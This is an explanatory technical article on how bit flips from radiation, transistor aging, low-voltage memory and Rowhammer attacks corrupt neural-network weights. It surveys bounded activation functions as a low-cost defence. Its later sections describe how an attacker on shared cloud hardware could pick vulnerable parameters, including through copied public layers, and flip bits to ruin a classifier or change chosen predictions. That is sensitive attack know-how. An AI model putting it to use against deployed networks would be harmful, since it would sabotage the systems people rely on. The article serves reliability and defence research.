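# Bounded activation functions as protection against bit-flip errors in neural networks

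## Bit flips, number formats and activation functions

A neural network computes its output by arithmetic on stored numbers, which hardware sometimes corrupts. The smallest such error is a bit flip, in which one binary digit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Most bit flips don't noticeably change a network's predictions, but a few turn a small number into an extremely large one, and a single flip of that kind can make a working image classifier useless. A bounded activation function, whose output always stays within a fixed finite range, limits how large a value one layer can pass to the next. Researchers have studied such functions as a low-overhead way to protect networks in cars, satellites and other equipment with little room for extra hardware.

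### What flips bits

Radiation is the classic cause of bit flips. A particle strikes a chip and frees electric charge, which collects in a transistor and causes a voltage spike that can leave a memory cell with the wrong value. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design for a satellite AI chip, cites an estimate of about 5 × 10^-10 flips per bit per day in low Earth orbit. For one commercial type of memory in the higher geostationary orbit, the rate is 4.66 × 10^-9 when the sun is quiet. A network with 25 million parameters (the numbers it learned in training) at 32 bits each takes up 800 million bits, so it would have about two flips every five days in low Earth orbit and nearly four a day in geostationary orbit. Extreme solar events can briefly raise the geostationary rate to 10^-2, which would mean millions of flips a day.

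Hardware can also produce errors without outside interference. Transistors switch more slowly as they age, and when a signal takes longer to cross a circuit than the clock allows, the circuit delivers a wrong result. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why the same amount of aging does more harm at a low supply voltage. A transistor's current depends on the margin between the supply voltage and the threshold voltage at which the transistor switches on. Aging raises the threshold and so reduces this margin, which is already smaller when the supply voltage is low.

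Designers lower memory voltage to save energy, even though this can cause bit errors. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) report in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* that the share of faulty memory bits rises exponentially as the voltage drops below the lowest error-free level. Using a network that could tolerate errors in 1% of its bits would save roughly 30% of the memory's energy.

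Attackers can flip bits on purpose. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of memory so rapidly that cells in a neighbouring row, which may hold another user's data, leak charge and flip. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way on a discrete graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large networks. They produced eight flips across the four memory banks they attacked. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models.

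### Why the hardware does not simply correct them

Error-correcting memory stores check bits beside the data. The usual code corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two. If three or more bits flip, the correction step may itself write wrong data without warning.

According to Lin and colleagues, error correction takes up 6.5% of the memory on the card in the 2025 attack and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Systems leave it off by default. Enabling it would have stopped that attack, but the stronger 2026 attack still caused about one uncorrectable double flip an hour with error correction on, and some triple flips corrupted data silently. Error correction has the same limit in low-voltage memory, where errors occur without an attacker. Stutz and colleagues calculate that if each bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more errors.

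The heavier alternative is triplication, in which three copies of a circuit do the same work and the majority result is used. This takes at least three times the chip area. Duplication takes at least twice the area, and it shows that the copies disagree but not which one is right. Tedeschi and colleagues therefore built a chip that duplicates its work only during critical tasks, and in that mode it loses 48% of its throughput. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2025) identifies the memory overhead of full redundancy as the obstacle for networks on small embedded processors.

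### Layers and activation functions

A network consists of layers, and each layer of many neurons. A neuron multiplies every input by a weight, sums the products, adds one more number (the bias), and applies an activation function f to the total:

y = f(w · x + b)

Here x is the inputs, w the weights and b the bias. The neuron's activation, y, is an input to the next layer. Convolutional layers, the usual kind for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so one corrupted weight can disturb a whole map of outputs.

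Five activation functions matter for what follows.

| Function | Formula | Output range |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 upward, without limit |
| ReLU6 | min(max(0, x), 6) | 0 to 6 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^(-x)) | 0 to 1 |
| Tanh | (e^x - e^(-x)) / (e^x + e^(-x)) | -1 to 1 |
| Hard sigmoid | 0 below -3; 1 above 3; x/6 + 0.5 between | 0 to 1 |

Given an input of 10^37, ReLU returns 10^37. ReLU6 returns 6, and the other three return 1.

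Most of the networks in this literature nevertheless started with ReLU. *Three Decades of Activations* (Kunc and Kléma, 2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, reports that the sigmoid dominated the field before ReLU arrived. The sigmoid saturates, meaning that its curve is almost flat for large positive or negative inputs. This flatness makes the sigmoid and tanh interesting as protection, but it also put people off using them because it hinders training. Training adjusts each weight according to a slope that contains one factor for every activation function between the weight and the output. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so ten sigmoid layers contribute a combined factor of less than one millionth, and the early layers hardly learn, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem. ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 for every positive input and is also quick to compute. The textbook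 *Learning to Play* (2026) describes deep ReLU networks as much easier to train than sigmoid ones. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which introduced the image classifier AlexNet, gave faster training as its reason for using "non-saturating neurons".

### Number formats

How much harm a flip can do depends first of all on how the computer writes the number down. The common format for network parameters is 32-bit floating point (FP32), a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and 23 hold the mantissa, the digits after the leading 1. For ordinary numbers the value is

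(-1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(E - 127)

where E is the stored exponent, a whole number from 1 to 254. The codes 0 and 255 have special uses.

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) uses 0.15625 as an example. It equals 1.25 × 2^-3, so E is 124, or 01111100 in binary. The first digit is the top exponent bit, with a place value of 128. Flipping it from 0 to 1 raises E to 252, and the number becomes 1.25 × 2^125. The table compares this flip with other single flips in the same number.

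| Bit flipped in 0.15625 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | -0.15625 |
| Top exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1.25 × 2^125, about 5.3 × 10^37 |
| Second exponent bit (1 to 0) | 1.25 × 2^-67, about 8.5 × 10^-21 |
| Lowest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 0.3125 |
| First mantissa bit (0 to 1) | 0.21875 |
| 16th mantissa bit (0 to 1) | about 0.1562519 |

(For the last row, Hong and colleagues print 0.15625828, which does not follow from the format, but this does not affect the point.) Flipping a mantissa bit changes the size of an ordinary number by at most half. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 only shrinks the number, which changes a small parameter only slightly. When Hong and colleagues checked the sign and exponent bits of five small image classifiers, every flip that reduced accuracy by more than a tenth was from 0 to 1.

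The top exponent bit is 0 in every number with an absolute value below 2. In the road-scene networks of Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, over 99.9% of the parameters are in this range, so nearly all of them are vulnerable to the most damaging flip, which changes that bit from 0 to 1.

Numbers from 1 up to 2 are a special case because their stored exponent is 127, or 01111111, and flipping its top bit makes it all ones, a pattern FP32 reserves for infinity and NaN ("not a number", the code for undefined results). The result is infinity if the mantissa is all zeros, as it is for exactly 1, and NaN otherwise. Almost any later sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN.

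Papers number the top exponent bit differently. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues call it bit 30, Hong and colleagues call it bit 31, and Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) call it bit 1 in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

Shorter floating-point formats have the same problem. BF16, a 16-bit format, has the same eight exponent bits as FP32 and allows the same jump. FP16, the other common 16-bit format, has five exponent bits, so flipping the top one multiplies a small number by 65,536 and turns 0.15625 into 10,240. Lin and colleagues used their real Rowhammer flips on FP16 classifiers, trying 50 placements for each flip and reporting the worst result. A flip in the top exponent bit reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. Mantissa flips never lowered any of the five networks' accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

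Fixed-point formats store each value as a whole number multiplied by a fixed scale, with no exponent. With eight bits and a scale of 1/128, the range runs from -1 to just under 1, and 0.15625 is stored as 20. Flipping the highest bit changes 20 to -108, which represents -0.84375. This is a large error for one weight, but the result stays within the range. Converting a trained network to such a format (quantisation) therefore limits its stored numbers before any activation function is applied. How tight that limit is depends on the format. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tested a common scheme that stores weights as 8-bit integers and biases as 32-bit integers, and a single flip in a 32-bit bias can change it by more than a billion steps.

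### Fault models

Almost all the evidence on bounded activation functions comes from fault injection, in which researchers flip bits on purpose, usually in software, and observe the effect on the output. The result depends on which bits they flip and how long the error lasts.

A weight fault is a bit flip in a stored parameter. Programs typically load the parameters into memory once, so they use the wrong value in every prediction until the parameters are reloaded. A neuron fault is a bit flip in an intermediate result, which the next input overwrites. Geissler and colleagues therefore kept each weight fault in place for a run of 1,000 images but drew a new neuron fault for every image. Trained weights cluster tightly around zero, while intermediate results spread more widely and vary with the input, so flips in the sign bit and the lower exponent bits cause a larger share of the damage from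 neuron faults than from weight faults.

Some experiments flip exactly one bit and record the effect. This suits studies of rare radiation strikes, or of an attacker who can flip only one bit. Other experiments set a fault rate, the probability that any given stored bit is flipped. In the 800-million-bit network from earlier, a rate of 10^-7 gives about 80 flips at once, and a rate of 1% gives eight million. *DRIFT* (2026), a study of image-generating networks, describes relating a model's performance to this rate as the common way to quantify resilience.

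Error rates with the same value are not always comparable, because papers define them differently. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) defines its rate as the probability that a number is selected, and exactly one bit flips in each selected number. At low rates, applying the same probability to each bit instead would produce about 32 times as many flips in FP32. Both definitions treat errors as independent, but errors in real memory are not always independent. Stutz and colleagues show measurements from one chip whose faulty bits line up along columns.

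### Measures of damage

The relative accuracy drop compares a classifier's accuracy before and after the fault:

(accuracy before - accuracy after) / accuracy before

Hong and colleagues call a parameter vulnerable if flipping just one of its bits can cause a relative accuracy drop of more than 0.1, their threshold for serious damage. A fall from 80% to 72%, for example, is a relative drop of 0.1.

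The silent data corruption rate instead compares results image by image. Geissler and colleagues calculate it as the share of images classified correctly without a fault that the network misclassifies with one, when no crash or warning reveals the error. They count runs that produce infinity or NaN separately, reasoning that a real system can detect these values and repeat the calculation or switch to a backup. A protection that turns NaNs into ordinary wrong answers could therefore increase this rate. Accuracy can also show less damage than this rate does, because an image that a fault happens to correct offsets one that it causes the network to misclassify.

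In segmentation, a network assigns a class such as road or vegetation to every pixel. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues measure the percentage of pixels whose class differs from the same network's fault-free output, rather than from the true scene.

Any average of these figures depends heavily on which bits the experiment included. If only the top exponent bit does harm, flips spread evenly over all 32 bits will do 1/32 of the average damage of flips to that bit alone. Geissler and colleagues mostly flipped only the sign and exponent bits, so their rates are well above what evenly spread flips would give.

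## How an error grows through ReLU layers and what a bound changes

A corrupted weight does its first damage inside a single neuron. If a flip changes the weight by Δw, and the weight multiplies an input x, the neuron's weighted sum shifts by

δ = x · Δw

The same flip therefore does more harm where the input is large. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that in the trials where random flips ruined OPT-125M, a small language model, the faults responsible were in weights that multiply one unusually large input. That input reaches about 6, while its neighbours mostly stay between -0.2 and 0.2, so an error in one of its weights changes the output about 30 times as much as the same error in a neighbour's weight.

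The size of Δw depends on which bit flips. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^p), where p is the bit's position in the exponent counted from 0 at the low end, so the factor ranges from 2 for the lowest exponent bit to 2^128 for the top one. *RangeGuard* (2026) describes this growth as double-exponential for BF16, which has the same exponent as FP32. A weight with magnitude below 2 stays below 2 after any single flip outside the top exponent bit, because the stored exponent cannot exceed 127 while the top bit is 0. A single flip in an ordinary FP32 weight therefore causes an error that is either below 4 or enormous, and almost never one in between.

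### From one layer to the next

ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs, so it does not shrink a positive error. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) works through the cases for a neuron whose correct sum y is positive. If an error shifts the sum by δ and the sum stays positive, the output also changes by δ. If the shift pushes the sum below zero, ReLU returns 0 and the output changes by -y. An error can therefore lower the output by at most y, but ReLU does not limit how much an error can raise it.

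Each neuron in the next layer multiplies the error by a weight and, if its weighted sum stays positive, passes the result on in full. Along a single chain of neurons, the error after several layers is the original error times all the weights along the chain. Weights of 0.1 would reduce the error tenfold at each layer, but an error of 10^37 would still take 37 layers to fall to 1.

In a real network, each neuron usually takes input from many neurons in the previous layer. Suppose the later layers have 100 neurons each and every connecting weight is 0.1. Once the error has reached every neuron in one layer, each neuron in the next layer adds up 100 inputs that carry the error, so the error grows by a factor of 100 × 0.1 = 10 per layer. FP32 cannot hold a number above about 3.4 × 10^38, so an error of 10^37 becomes infinity within two more layers. Subtracting infinity from infinity then gives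 NaN. *ATTNChecker* (2024), which deals with hardware errors in language-model training, treats extremely large values as a separate fault type because they can turn into infinity in this way.

Positive and negative weights partly cancel in a trained network, so the error usually grows more slowly than this. Bacellar and colleagues model the average case by assuming that each layer multiplies the incoming error by a fixed gain and adds some error from its own flipped bits. As depth increases, the total error levels off if the gain is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1.

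Now replace ReLU with a function whose outputs all lie in a range of width R. The correct activation and the faulty one are both in that range, so they differ by at most R, however large δ was. If the next weight is v, the later weighted sum shifts by at most

R · |v|

and if several corrupted neurons feed the same sum, by at most

R · (|v₁| + |v₂| + ...)

The second limit matters in convolutional layers, where one corrupted weight disturbs a whole map of outputs. A 3 × 3 filter in the next layer takes nine values from that map. With ReLU6 and nine weights of 0.1, the errors can shift the filter's sum by up to 5.4, which is large for a network whose activations never exceed 6.

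### A worked example

Without a fault, a ReLU neuron with one weight of 0.5, an input of 1 and no bias outputs 0.5. If the next layer multiplies this output by 0.1, the neuron contributes 0.05 to the next sum. Flipping the top exponent bit of the neuron's weight multiplies the weight by 2^128, from 0.5 to 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38.

The table gives the resulting shift in the next layer's sum. For comparison, it includes a mild fault in which the first mantissa bit flips, changing 0.5 to 0.75. The last column repeats the top-bit flip for a weight of -0.5.

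| Function | Top exponent bit, weight 0.5 | First mantissa bit, weight 0.5 | Top exponent bit, weight -0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.7 × 10^37 | 0.025 | 0 |
| ReLU6 | 0.55 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Tanh | 0.054 | 0.017 | -0.054 |
| Sigmoid | 0.038 | 0.006 | -0.038 |
| Hard sigmoid | 0.042 | 0.004 | -0.042 |
| ReLU, zeroing above 6 | -0.05 | 0.025 | 0 |

ReLU6 returns 6 instead of 0.5, so the shift is a tenth of the difference, or 0.55. The sigmoid returned 0.62 before the fault and can only rise to 1. Zeroing removes the neuron's contribution, which is a shift of -0.05. This shift is smaller than ReLU6's here because the correct activation is close to 0. If the input had been 10, the correct activation would have been 5, and the shift would have been 0.1 with ReLU6 and -0.5 with zeroing.

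With the negative weight, ReLU does better than the sigmoid because its output is 0 before and after the flip, while the sigmoid's falls from 0.38 to 0. If other inputs had kept the neuron's sum above zero, the flip would have set the ReLU output to 0. The next layer would have lost the neuron's normal contribution, but it would not have received a huge value.

This explains a pattern that Hong and colleagues found when they flipped single bits in FP32 image classifiers. About half the parameters were vulnerable, and in most layers the vulnerable ones were mostly positive. The researchers replaced ReLU with PReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope instead of setting them to zero. The vulnerable share of a small digit classifier's parameters rose from 50.2% to 99.2%.

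Negative weights were also vulnerable in the first and last layers of another digit classifier. No ReLU follows the last layer to remove a large negative value. For the first layer, Hong and colleagues suggest that a corrupted weight acts much like a corrupted input image. The argument that ReLU removes errors in negative weights also requires inputs of zero or more. A preceding ReLU guarantees this, but first-layer inputs can be negative if pixel values are centred on zero.

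### The ceiling and the slope

A bounded function can reduce damage in two ways, shown separately in the first two columns of the table. Every bounded function has a ceiling that stops huge errors, which is why Bacellar and colleagues rank saturating functions above ReLU. Some also have a shallow slope, which shrinks small errors. ReLU6 has a slope of 1 between 0 and 6, so it passes on the mantissa error just as ReLU does. The sigmoid passes on at most a quarter of a small error, and the hard sigmoid at most a sixth. Tanh has a slope of 1 at zero and less elsewhere.

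An error is multiplied by the activation's slope and then by the next layer's weight, so larger weights learned in training can cancel the benefit of a shallow slope. *Revise Saturated Activation Functions* (2016) proposes a stretched sigmoid, 4 × sigmoid(x) - 2, which behaves like tanh near zero. According to the paper, the factor of 4 has the same effect as scaling up the initial weights and the learning rate.

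In the worked example, a plain sigmoid followed by a weight of 0.4 is equivalent to the stretched sigmoid followed by a weight of 0.1, apart from a constant that the bias can absorb. The mantissa flip then shifts the next sum by 0.023, almost as much as with ReLU6. The top-bit flip shifts it by 0.15, so the bound still limits the error. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit*, use the same trade-off between slope and weight size when they set the steepest slope to 1 and rescale the weights to match.

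Training does not necessarily make the weights four times as large, and a penalty on large weights would discourage it. But if a sigmoid network resists small errors better than a ReLU network, the sigmoid's slope can be the reason only if the sigmoid network's weights have stayed small.

The harm from an error depends on its size relative to the signals that the next layer learned to use, so activation functions are hard to compare by the width of their ranges alone. ReLU6 has a range six times as wide as the sigmoid's, but an error in ReLU6 can still be smaller relative to normal variation. If a sigmoid neuron normally varies between 0.4 and 0.6, a jump from 0.6 to 1 is twice its normal variation. If a ReLU6 neuron normally varies between 0 and 3, a jump from 3 to 6 only equals its normal variation.

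### The theory of failing neurons

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, ask how many neurons can fail before a network's output becomes too inaccurate. They borrow two kinds of failure from distributed computing. A crashed neuron sends 0, and a Byzantine neuron sends an arbitrary value. Flipping the top exponent bit resembles a Byzantine failure.

If there is no limit on the value a neuron can send, no network can tolerate even one Byzantine neuron, because a neuron in the last hidden layer can send a value large enough to push the output past the permitted error.

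They therefore assume that no connection from a Byzantine neuron can carry a value larger than C in size. They also assume that the activation function is bounded, never decreases and has a steepest slope K, and that the output is a plain weighted sum. For a network with L hidden layers, the output error is then at most

C · Σ f_l · K^(L-l) · w_(L+1) · Π (N_m - f_m) · w_m

where the sum runs over the layers l = 1 to L, and the product over the layers m = l+1 to L. Layer l has N_l neurons, of which f_l fail, and w_l is the largest absolute weight leading into it. The largest weight leading to the output is w_(L+1). If the network is accurate to within ε′ without faults and the task requires only ε, it tolerates any failures that keep this expression below ε - ε′. A network with no spare accuracy tolerates nothing.

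In a network with two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid neurons each and no weight larger than 0.1, C is 1 and K is 1/4. One Byzantine neuron in the second layer can shift the output by up to 0.1. One in the first layer can shift it by up to 0.1 × (1/4 × 100 × 0.1) = 0.25, because its error passes through all 100 neurons of the second layer. Each further layer between the failure and the output multiplies the limit by 2.5. With a slope of 1, the factor would be 10.

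The proof uses C, the cap on the value a neuron sends, as the cap on the difference between the faulty value and the correct one. The two caps are equal if both values lie between 0 and 1. A tanh neuron's output can change from -1 to 1, a difference of 2, so the safe constant is R, the width of the output range.

The idea of a bounded connection comes from biology, where a synapse can carry only a limited amount of charge. In ordinary software, the value a connection carries is limited only by the largest number the format can hold. A bounded activation function limits the error from a corrupted weight, because the function is applied after the weight, but it does not limit the error from a fault that corrupts the activation later, on its way to the next layer.

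The formula is also pessimistic for deep networks, because it ignores saturation in the layers after the failure. Every neuron in the last hidden layer stays within its range whatever happens earlier, so the output of the example network cannot shift by more than 100 × 0.1 = 10. For a failure six layers before the last hidden one, the formula gives a bound of 24. It also assumes that the failing neurons have the largest weights and that the input is the worst possible one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider such worst cases too severe for random hardware faults. They show that for rare, independent crashes in wide layers where neighbouring neurons do similar work, the variance of the output error falls in proportion to the number of neurons. But their crashed neurons send 0, so this result has little bearing on huge values, and their approximation does not hold for ReLU.

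*On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) tested the growth law by switching off neurons in small random networks with four layers of four neurons. With ReLU, the output error rose with the fourth power of the slope, as the formula predicts. With the sigmoid, it did so only for very shallow slopes and then flattened out. Multiplying all the weights by ten raised the ReLU error by a factor of ten for each layer, while the sigmoid error eventually levelled off. Because the experiment switched neurons off rather than flipping bits, it supports the account of how errors spread but does not measure protection against corrupted memory. Making the slope very shallow also kept small digit classifiers from learning, even after more than a thousand passes through the data.

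### When larger errors do more harm

Limiting an error helps only if smaller errors do less damage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *BinFI*, call this property monotonicity, meaning that the larger of two errors with the same sign at the same place changes the output at least as much as the smaller one. Multiplication by a fixed weight has this property, as do ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of neighbouring values.

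A whole network has it only approximately, because an error can reach the output by several routes that partly cancel. Chen and colleagues give the example

100 · max(x - 1, 0) - max(x, 0)

where x is the error. An error of 0.5 changes the result by -0.5, an error of 1.01 by only -0.01, and an error of 2 by 98. This can happen in residual networks, where a shortcut adds a block's input to its output. Local response normalisation, a step in the original AlexNet that scales each activation according to its neighbours, can turn a larger input into a smaller output. The activation function Swish, x · sigmoid(x), falls and then rises again as x increases.

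These exceptions mattered little for single flips in intermediate results stored as 32-bit fixed-point numbers. Chen and colleagues used monotonicity to search for the lowest bit in each number whose flip corrupts the output, assuming that flipping any higher bit would also corrupt it and flipping any lower bit would not. They found 99.56% of the critical bits in the systems they tested, with about a fifth of the work of trying every bit.

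*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) limits values so that a high-bit flip has an effect similar to that of a low-bit flip, which the network can usually tolerate. This protection isn't guaranteed, because even a limited error can change the predicted class when two classes have close scores.

### Errors that get past a bound

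A bounded function turns infinity into a finite value (1 for the sigmoid, 6 for ReLU6), but the sigmoid of NaN is still NaN. A range check that tests whether a value exceeds a threshold also leaves NaN in place, because the comparison is false. If the weight in the worked example had been 1.5, the flip would have produced NaN. Physical faults can create many NaNs at once. In *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a single electromagnetic pulse turned about 1.3% of the weights in each chunk into NaN in FP32, and about 0.1% in FP16.

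A bound also does not restore the information a neuron carried. In the worked example, the corrupted ReLU6 neuron returns 6 for almost every positive input, so its output no longer depends on how strongly the feature is present. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes the same effect in integer networks, where a flipped high bit in a bias drives a channel to its limit on every input and clipping keeps it there. Geissler and colleagues note that when several values exceed the threshold, setting them all to the same value also erases the differences between them.

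The position of the bound matters too. In an example from the 2020 study by Chen and colleagues, max-pooling follows a ReLU limited to 10, and a later ReLU is limited to 1,000. A fault raises the pooled value from 2 to 1,026. The first limit comes too early to help, and the second only reduces the value to 1,000. Applying the limit of 10 again after pooling would reduce it to 10. In networks that already used tanh, adding limits at such points still substantially reduced the rate of wrong outputs.

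The final layer of a classifier usually has no bounded activation function of this kind. It produces one score per class, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities between 0 and 1. The classifier still picks the class with the highest score, so a corrupted weight that makes one score enormous can produce the same answer for nearly every image. Limiting the scores does not solve this, because a wrong class held at the highest normal score may still score above the right one. Chen and colleagues tried limits on the last layer and found them ineffective. They suggest duplicating that layer's computation instead, which would add little computation overall. In VGG16, a large image classifier, the last layer accounts for only 0.0047% of the values that a fault could strike.

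## ReLU6 and tanh against single bit flips and deliberate attack

Hong and colleagues tested bounded activation functions as a defense against deliberate attack. In their scenario, a company runs a network on a cloud server, and an attacker who rents space on the same machine can flip bits in the memory that holds the network's parameters. Because the attacker looks for the most damaging flip, average accuracy under random errors is a poor guide to the danger. The researchers therefore checked parameters one by one to see whether any single bit flip caused a relative accuracy drop of more than 0.1.

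### Nineteen classifiers, one flip at a time

They tested 19 image classifiers: eight for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), six for small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and five for larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). The digit networks have between 21,840 and 85,670 parameters, few enough for the team to flip each bit of every parameter in turn and measure accuracy on all 10,000 validation images after each flip. Doing the same for the ImageNet version of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days.

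For the larger networks, Hong and colleagues took three shortcuts. They measured accuracy on a tenth of the validation images. They flipped only exponent bits in the CIFAR-10 networks, and only the top exponent bit in the ImageNet networks. They tested only 20,000 randomly chosen parameters in each ImageNet network, and averaged the results over five such draws.

Skipping bits can only lower the count of vulnerable parameters, so the ImageNet shares are, if anything, too low, though probably not by much. For the CIFAR-10 version of AlexNet, the team tried all the exponent bits and found 1,185,964 harmful flips in 1,185,957 vulnerable parameters. Almost every vulnerable parameter therefore had exactly one harmful bit, nearly always the top exponent bit.

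In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40.5% and 51.0% of the parameters were vulnerable. The exception was the digit network with PReLU, which lets large negative values through. If removing ReLU's limit on negative values doubles the number of vulnerable parameters, adding a limit on positive values should remove most of those that remain with ReLU.

Other design choices made little difference. Doubling the width of a network left the vulnerable share almost unchanged. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range, both tend to keep parameters small, but they lowered the share by at most 6.3 percentage points, whether used separately or together. The number format makes this unsurprising, because a flip that multiplies a weight by 2^128 is just as destructive if the weight starts half as large.

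The damage was usually far above the threshold, which was a relative accuracy drop of 0.1. All 19 networks contained parameters in which one bit flip could remove more than 90% of the network's accuracy. When Hong and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.8, almost as many parameters were still vulnerable in three of the ImageNet networks.

### Replacing ReLU

The team then tried replacing ReLU with each of three bounded functions: ReLU6, tanh, and one they call ReLU-A. ReLU-A is a ReLU capped in each layer at the largest activation they had observed there on validation images. They either trained the network from scratch with the new function or swapped it into a trained network without retraining.

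| Network | Activation function | Accuracy without faults | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | ReLU | 98.13% | 50.2% |
| Digit network | ReLU6, trained from scratch | 98.16% | 1.4% |
| Digit network | Tanh, trained from scratch | 97.25% | 2.3% |
| Digit network | ReLU6, swapped in | 95.71% | 2.4% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | ReLU | 56.52% | 47.34% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | ReLU6, swapped in | 39.80% | 2.8% |
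| AlexNet (ImageNet) | ReLU-A, swapped in | 56.52% | 5.32% |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | ReLU | 64.28% | 41.13% |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | ReLU6, swapped in | 38.58% | 11.67% |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | ReLU-A, swapped in | 64.28% | 12.14% |

In the digit network, every bounded function reduced the number of vulnerable parameters by at least 95%. Training with ReLU6 from the start did not reduce accuracy. Swapping ReLU6 in after training gave an accuracy of 95.71%. This is either a drop of 2.4 points or no change, because Hong and colleagues report two accuracies for the ReLU version, 98.13% beside these results and 95.71% in their overview of the 19 classifiers.

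Switching to ReLU6 in the ImageNet networks reduced accuracy too much to be useful. AlexNet lost 30% of its accuracy in relative terms and VGG16 lost 40%, when the researchers counted a 10% loss as serious. This loss occurs even when no bits flip, because the networks had learned to use activations above 6 and ReLU6 caps them at that value.

ReLU-A avoids that loss while still removing most of the vulnerable parameters. However, the team appears to have used the same validation images to set the ceiling and to measure accuracy. A ceiling set at the largest activation in a group of images cannot change any prediction for those images, so the unchanged accuracy is weak evidence about new images, whose activations could exceed the ceiling. The highest observed activation is also a loose limit, and later researchers searched for lower ceilings that keep accuracy intact.

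The evidence for tanh is thin because it comes from a single small network, though Chen, Li and Pattabiraman later retested the substitution when they developed their own range limits. The vulnerable share also does not show how much damage remains, because a flip that removes 9% of the accuracy counts as harmless and Hong and colleagues do not report the protected networks' average accuracy after a flip.

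### The unprotected last layer

Hong and colleagues point to the last layer, which has no ReLU to replace, as a weakness that the swap does not fix.

The size of the digit network's last layer fits this explanation. The layer has 510 parameters (50 weights for each of ten classes, plus ten biases), and the tanh version had 507 vulnerable parameters across the whole network. The version trained with ReLU6 had 313, likely because many ReLU6 neurons output exactly 0 for most digits, while tanh neurons rarely do. A weight multiplied by 0 does no harm, however large it becomes. The version with ReLU6 swapped in had 542 vulnerable parameters, so at least 32 of them were in earlier layers.

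The last layer could account for all the parameters that remained vulnerable in AlexNet, but for no more than about a quarter of those in VGG16. In both networks it connects 4,096 neurons to 1,000 classes and has about 4.1 million parameters, which is 6.7% of AlexNet's total but only 3.0% of VGG16's. VGG16's other vulnerable parameters must be weights in earlier layers whose errors did serious damage even after a bounded activation function had limited them.

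Convolutional weights are one possible cause, because a single corrupted weight can push a whole map of activations to the ceiling. They make up about 11% of VGG16's parameters and 4% of AlexNet's. This is a guess, since Hong and colleagues do not break the figures down by layer. However, ReLU6 did barely better than ReLU-A in VGG16, which suggests that a somewhat lower ceiling would not have solved the problem.

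### An attacker who can aim

How much these reductions help depends on what the attacker can control. If flips land at random and only the top exponent bit matters, ReLU-A lowers the chance that any one flip seriously damages VGG16 from about 1.3% (41.1% divided by 32 bits) to 0.4%. If an attacker makes 100 independent flips, the chance that at least one does serious damage falls from about 73% to 32%.

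The bounded function would cut the success rate from 41% to 12% for an attacker who can flip the top exponent bit of some parameter but doesn't know which parameters are vulnerable. It offers almost no protection against an attacker who knows the network and can flip a chosen bit, because that attacker needs only one vulnerable parameter, and 12.1% of VGG16's parameters, nearly 17 million, are still vulnerable.

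An attacker may not find it difficult to know the network, because developers often build a classifier by copying the early layers of a public network and training only the rest. Hong and colleagues built traffic-sign and flower classifiers this way and found that every vulnerable parameter in the copied layers of the public network was also vulnerable in the new one. An attacker could therefore look for these parameters in the public network in advance.

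The team also simulated Rowhammer attacks on unprotected ImageNet networks, using records of real flips in 12 memory modules. An attacker with precise control over where the flips landed could find a usable flip within minutes at most, for every network. The team tested attacks without such control only on VGG16. These caused serious damage in an average of 15.6 of 25 runs per module, from 24 on the most susceptible module to one on a much more resistant module. In that one run, a single flip removed over 99.9% of the accuracy. Only six of the 300 runs crashed the program, so a victim would often have had no obvious sign of the attack.

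Hong and colleagues did not repeat these simulations with bounded functions. They expect that an attacker would still succeed, but less often.

Some attackers may want to change specific predictions while leaving the network otherwise usable. In three of the smaller classifiers, the team looked for single flips that changed the answer for one chosen image while lowering overall accuracy by less than 5%. Such flips were rarer, but 141 of them made one digit network classify a particular 4 as a 6. An error this selective must leave most predictions intact, so the activations it produces may well stay below any ceiling.

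### Attacks on biases and on the activation function itself

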